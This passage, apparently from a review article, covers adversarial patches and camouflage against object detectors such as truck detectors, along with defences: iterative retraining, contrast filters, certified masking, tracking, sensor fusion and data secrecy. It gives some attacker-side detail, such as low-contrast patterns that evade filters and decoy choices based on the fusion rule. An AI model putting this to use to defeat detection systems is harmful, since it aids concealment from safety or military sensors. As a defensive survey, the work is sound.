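Serrano and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution. Their experiment didn't test this, because the surrogates and targets were all trained on FaceForensics++. Only the test pictures came from elsewhere, so the attacker always had a surrogate trained on the same dataset as the target. The study instead tests whether a defence still works on pictures from a different source. The equivalent for trucks would be a detector hardened on summer photographs and then tested on adversarial paint in the snow.

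### Retraining after each new pattern

A builder who discovers a new camouflage can add it to the training data, and the attacker can then design another against the retrained detector. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, 2026) repeated this cycle for five rounds with YOLOv10 and patches that hide people. In each round they designed one or three new patches against the latest detector, pasted them onto about a quarter of the people in COCO's training photographs, and trained the detector for 100 passes through the photographs.

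A handful of patterns was therefore enough for each retraining, though the program pasted them into very many photographs. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, with average precision for people, averaged over several overlap limits, dropping from 0.59 to 0.58.

The protection was incomplete. Bayer and colleagues tested each detector on four new patches, made in the same way as the training patches. Plain grey squares lowered the original detector's average precision to 0.52 just by covering part of the person. When the builder trained on only the newest patch, adversarial patches lowered average precision by another 0.10 on average.

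When the builder trained on only the three newest patches, the new detector did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training data prevented this, but retraining still only partly restored the detector's performance against later patches. Five rounds were too few to show whether either side would eventually win.

The builder also has to decide how often the pattern should appear in the new training pictures. Bayer and colleagues warn that a detector trained on too many people wearing a patch may treat the patch as part of a person and raise more false alarms. Similarly, if most of the trucks in the new pictures have stripes, the detector might mistake a striped shed for a truck, and the attacker could use stripes on decoys.

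Computing one patch took about 3.5 hours on a single graphics card. Putting it on a vehicle probably takes longer, since a week passed between the two sets of Peugeot photographs. A builder can send a retrained model to many detectors at once, but only after someone has noticed the misses and collected pictures of the new pattern. A detector that overlooks striped trucks won't collect those pictures by itself. Brave1's spokesman described a cycle of this kind in Ukraine but gave no figures for its speed.

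In Bayer and colleagues' experiment, the builder also had the exact pixels of every patch. A builder facing new paint may have only a few blurred drone photographs of it. He could copy the paint onto a 3D model of the truck and render thousands of views, but the experiment doesn't show how well this would work or how many real photographs he would need.

### Removing the pattern before detection

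Some defences look for the adversarial pattern and blur or cover it. Jedi searches for areas with unusually unpredictable detail. SAC and NAPGuard each use a second network trained to find patches. In Zhang and colleagues' filmed tests, results for all four sets of clothes were exactly the same with either of these two defences as with none, probably because they didn't recognise a whole outfit as a patch.

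Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look for strong local contrast instead. Their filter, ASD, turns the picture grey and compares the four pixels in each small square. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. A checkerboard with the values 0.9 and 0.1 has a contrast of

(0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.8

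while grass with the values 0.45, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52 has a contrast of about 0.05. The filter averages the contrast over neighbouring squares and blurs the areas where it exceeds 0.17. It repeats this with larger squares to catch coarser patterns.

An attacker who knows about the filter can respond with a low-contrast pattern. Against square patches, the filter alone gave an AP50 of 84% when the attacker didn't know about it and 59% when the attacker did. The researchers therefore combined it with a detector adversarially trained on faint changes. That detector resists weak patterns, so the attacker has to use strong ones, which the filter can find. Together, the filter and detector gave an AP50 of 93% against the uninformed attacker and 88% against the informed one.

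Clothes remained harder to defend against. Under informed attack, the combination had an AP50 of 70% for patterned clothes and 55% for camouflage-coloured ones, whose muted colours give the filter less contrast to detect. Its AP50 on ordinary photographs of people was 96%. On all of COCO's classes, a stricter measure of average precision fell from 0.374 to 0.349.

Other detectors lost more accuracy on ordinary photographs. A hardened YOLOv8 had an AP50 of only 66% on them, even without the filter. The full filter runs the detector four times on each picture, which raised the time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. A version that runs the detector once took 23.3 milliseconds and gave an AP50 of 79% against informed patches.

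The combination of adversarial training and the filter also detected every person in 384 filmed frames of people wearing real adversarial clothes. Adversarial training alone had already reached 99% or more, so this test shows little about what the filter adds. The clothes were also designed against an undefended detector, so the test doesn't show how well the combination would work against an informed attacker.

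### Guarantees against a single patch

Certified defences come with a proof that no pattern of a stated kind can succeed, whatever the attacker knows. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, first with everything on one side covered and then with everything on the other side covered. At least some of these masks hide the attacker's whole patch, wherever it is.

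Suppose a truck spans pixels 200 to 400 across the picture, and a patch covers pixels 220 to 284. A mask over everything left of pixel 300 hides the patch and leaves half of the truck visible. If the detector recognises the truck from that half, changing the patch can't prevent the detection. A final step merges duplicate boxes.

Xiang and colleagues' guarantee covers a single patch of a stated size, for example 1% of the picture, which is 64 by 64 pixels in a 640 by 640 picture. It applies only to objects that pass the check, and it ensures only that the detector will output a box with the right label covering part of the object. An earlier method, DetectorGuard, could certify only about 30% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 10% of those in COCO, even when the patch was far from the object. Xiang and colleagues certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, while ordinary performance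 fell by about 1%.

The guarantee that masking provides does not extend to adversarial camouflage, because when the pattern covers the whole vehicle, any mask that hides the pattern also hides the vehicle. Li and colleagues also object that certified methods handle only very small changes and are slow to run.

Newer work extends the guarantees without removing this limit. The method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that a harmful patch will trigger a warning, but not that the answer will be correct. It can certify pictures that earlier methods could not, such as those whose masked copies receive different labels. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computing needed but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

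### Checks over time and across sensors

Tracking software that remembers earlier detections also defends against patterns that work only from some angles or distances. It could raise an alarm when a detection suddenly stops, but this would not work if the detector never reported the truck, because the software would have no earlier detection to compare.

Tracking probably protected Sato and colleagues' simulated car from a laser attack, but the attacker hadn't planned for tracking. An informed attacker can do better. When Wang and colleagues redesigned their stickers around the car's braking distance, their simulated car ran stop signs it had obeyed before.

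Combining sensors helps only if the builder chooses the right rule for combining their detections. Suppose an ordinary camera misses a painted truck 60% of the time and a thermal camera misses it 10% of the time, independently. A system that reports a truck when either camera detects one misses 6% of the painted trucks, while a system that requires both cameras to detect it misses 64%.

For decoys the effect is reversed. A decoy that fools the ordinary camera 60% of the time and the thermal camera 10% of the time causes a false alarm 64% of the time under the "either" rule and 6% under the "both" rule. The detector's builder has to decide whether a missed truck or a false alarm is worse, and an attacker who can guess the rule knows whether to hide trucks or build decoys.

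The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently. An informed attacker can make them fail together, as the designers of the clothes with both a visible and a thermal pattern did. But those designers had to solve two problems at once, so a second sensor at least makes hiding harder.

### Keeping the training data secret

If the builder keeps the training data secret, the attacker has to train a surrogate on other pictures. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, attacks designed against one model fooled another much less often when the two were trained on different pictures. Secrecy also makes it harder to design a cheap, partial decoy.

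This protection is weaker if the builder fine-tuned a public model, because some of the public model's weaknesses probably survive fine-tuning. Bayer and colleagues tried their patches on 21 other detectors from the YOLO family, using only the fact that all of them were trained on COCO. In several of their set-ups, patches from later rounds lowered these detectors' scores more than first-round patches did.

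Keeping the training data secret also doesn't hide what a target looks like, and an attacker needs to know only that to repaint a truck or build a complete decoy. Secrecy doesn't help much once an attacker has the detector itself, as Swearingen's project did.

Protecting the model may matter more than protecting the data. Zhang and colleagues' clothes succeeded far more often when the attacker could design them using the hardened model. There is no comparable figure for the training data, because none of these tests varied only the attacker's knowledge of the data.

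Secrecy also keeps out people who would report weaknesses. Wang and colleagues, for instance, couldn't establish why most of their altered signs failed on commercial cars. Customers who can't inspect the data also can't check whether it lacks snow, stripes or a particular kind of vehicle. A builder can partly avoid these problems by giving the data and the model to selected testers under a confidentiality agreement.

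DARPA's *SABER* programme is meant to test AI in the American military's own battlefield equipment against deliberate attack, since much of the earlier work on robustness dealt with natural changes in the data. DARPA says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so their results may not hold in real operations.

In a call for proposals that covers ground and air vehicles, DARPA asks for red-teaming tools, which are used to attack one's own systems to find their weaknesses. The attacks of concern include tampering with training data, printed patches and stealing a model, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). DARPA confirms in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)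 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the programme excludes language models and covers attacks on the computer running a model. The call and the FAQ date from March and April 2025, when DARPA was still recruiting teams, so they contain plans but no test results.
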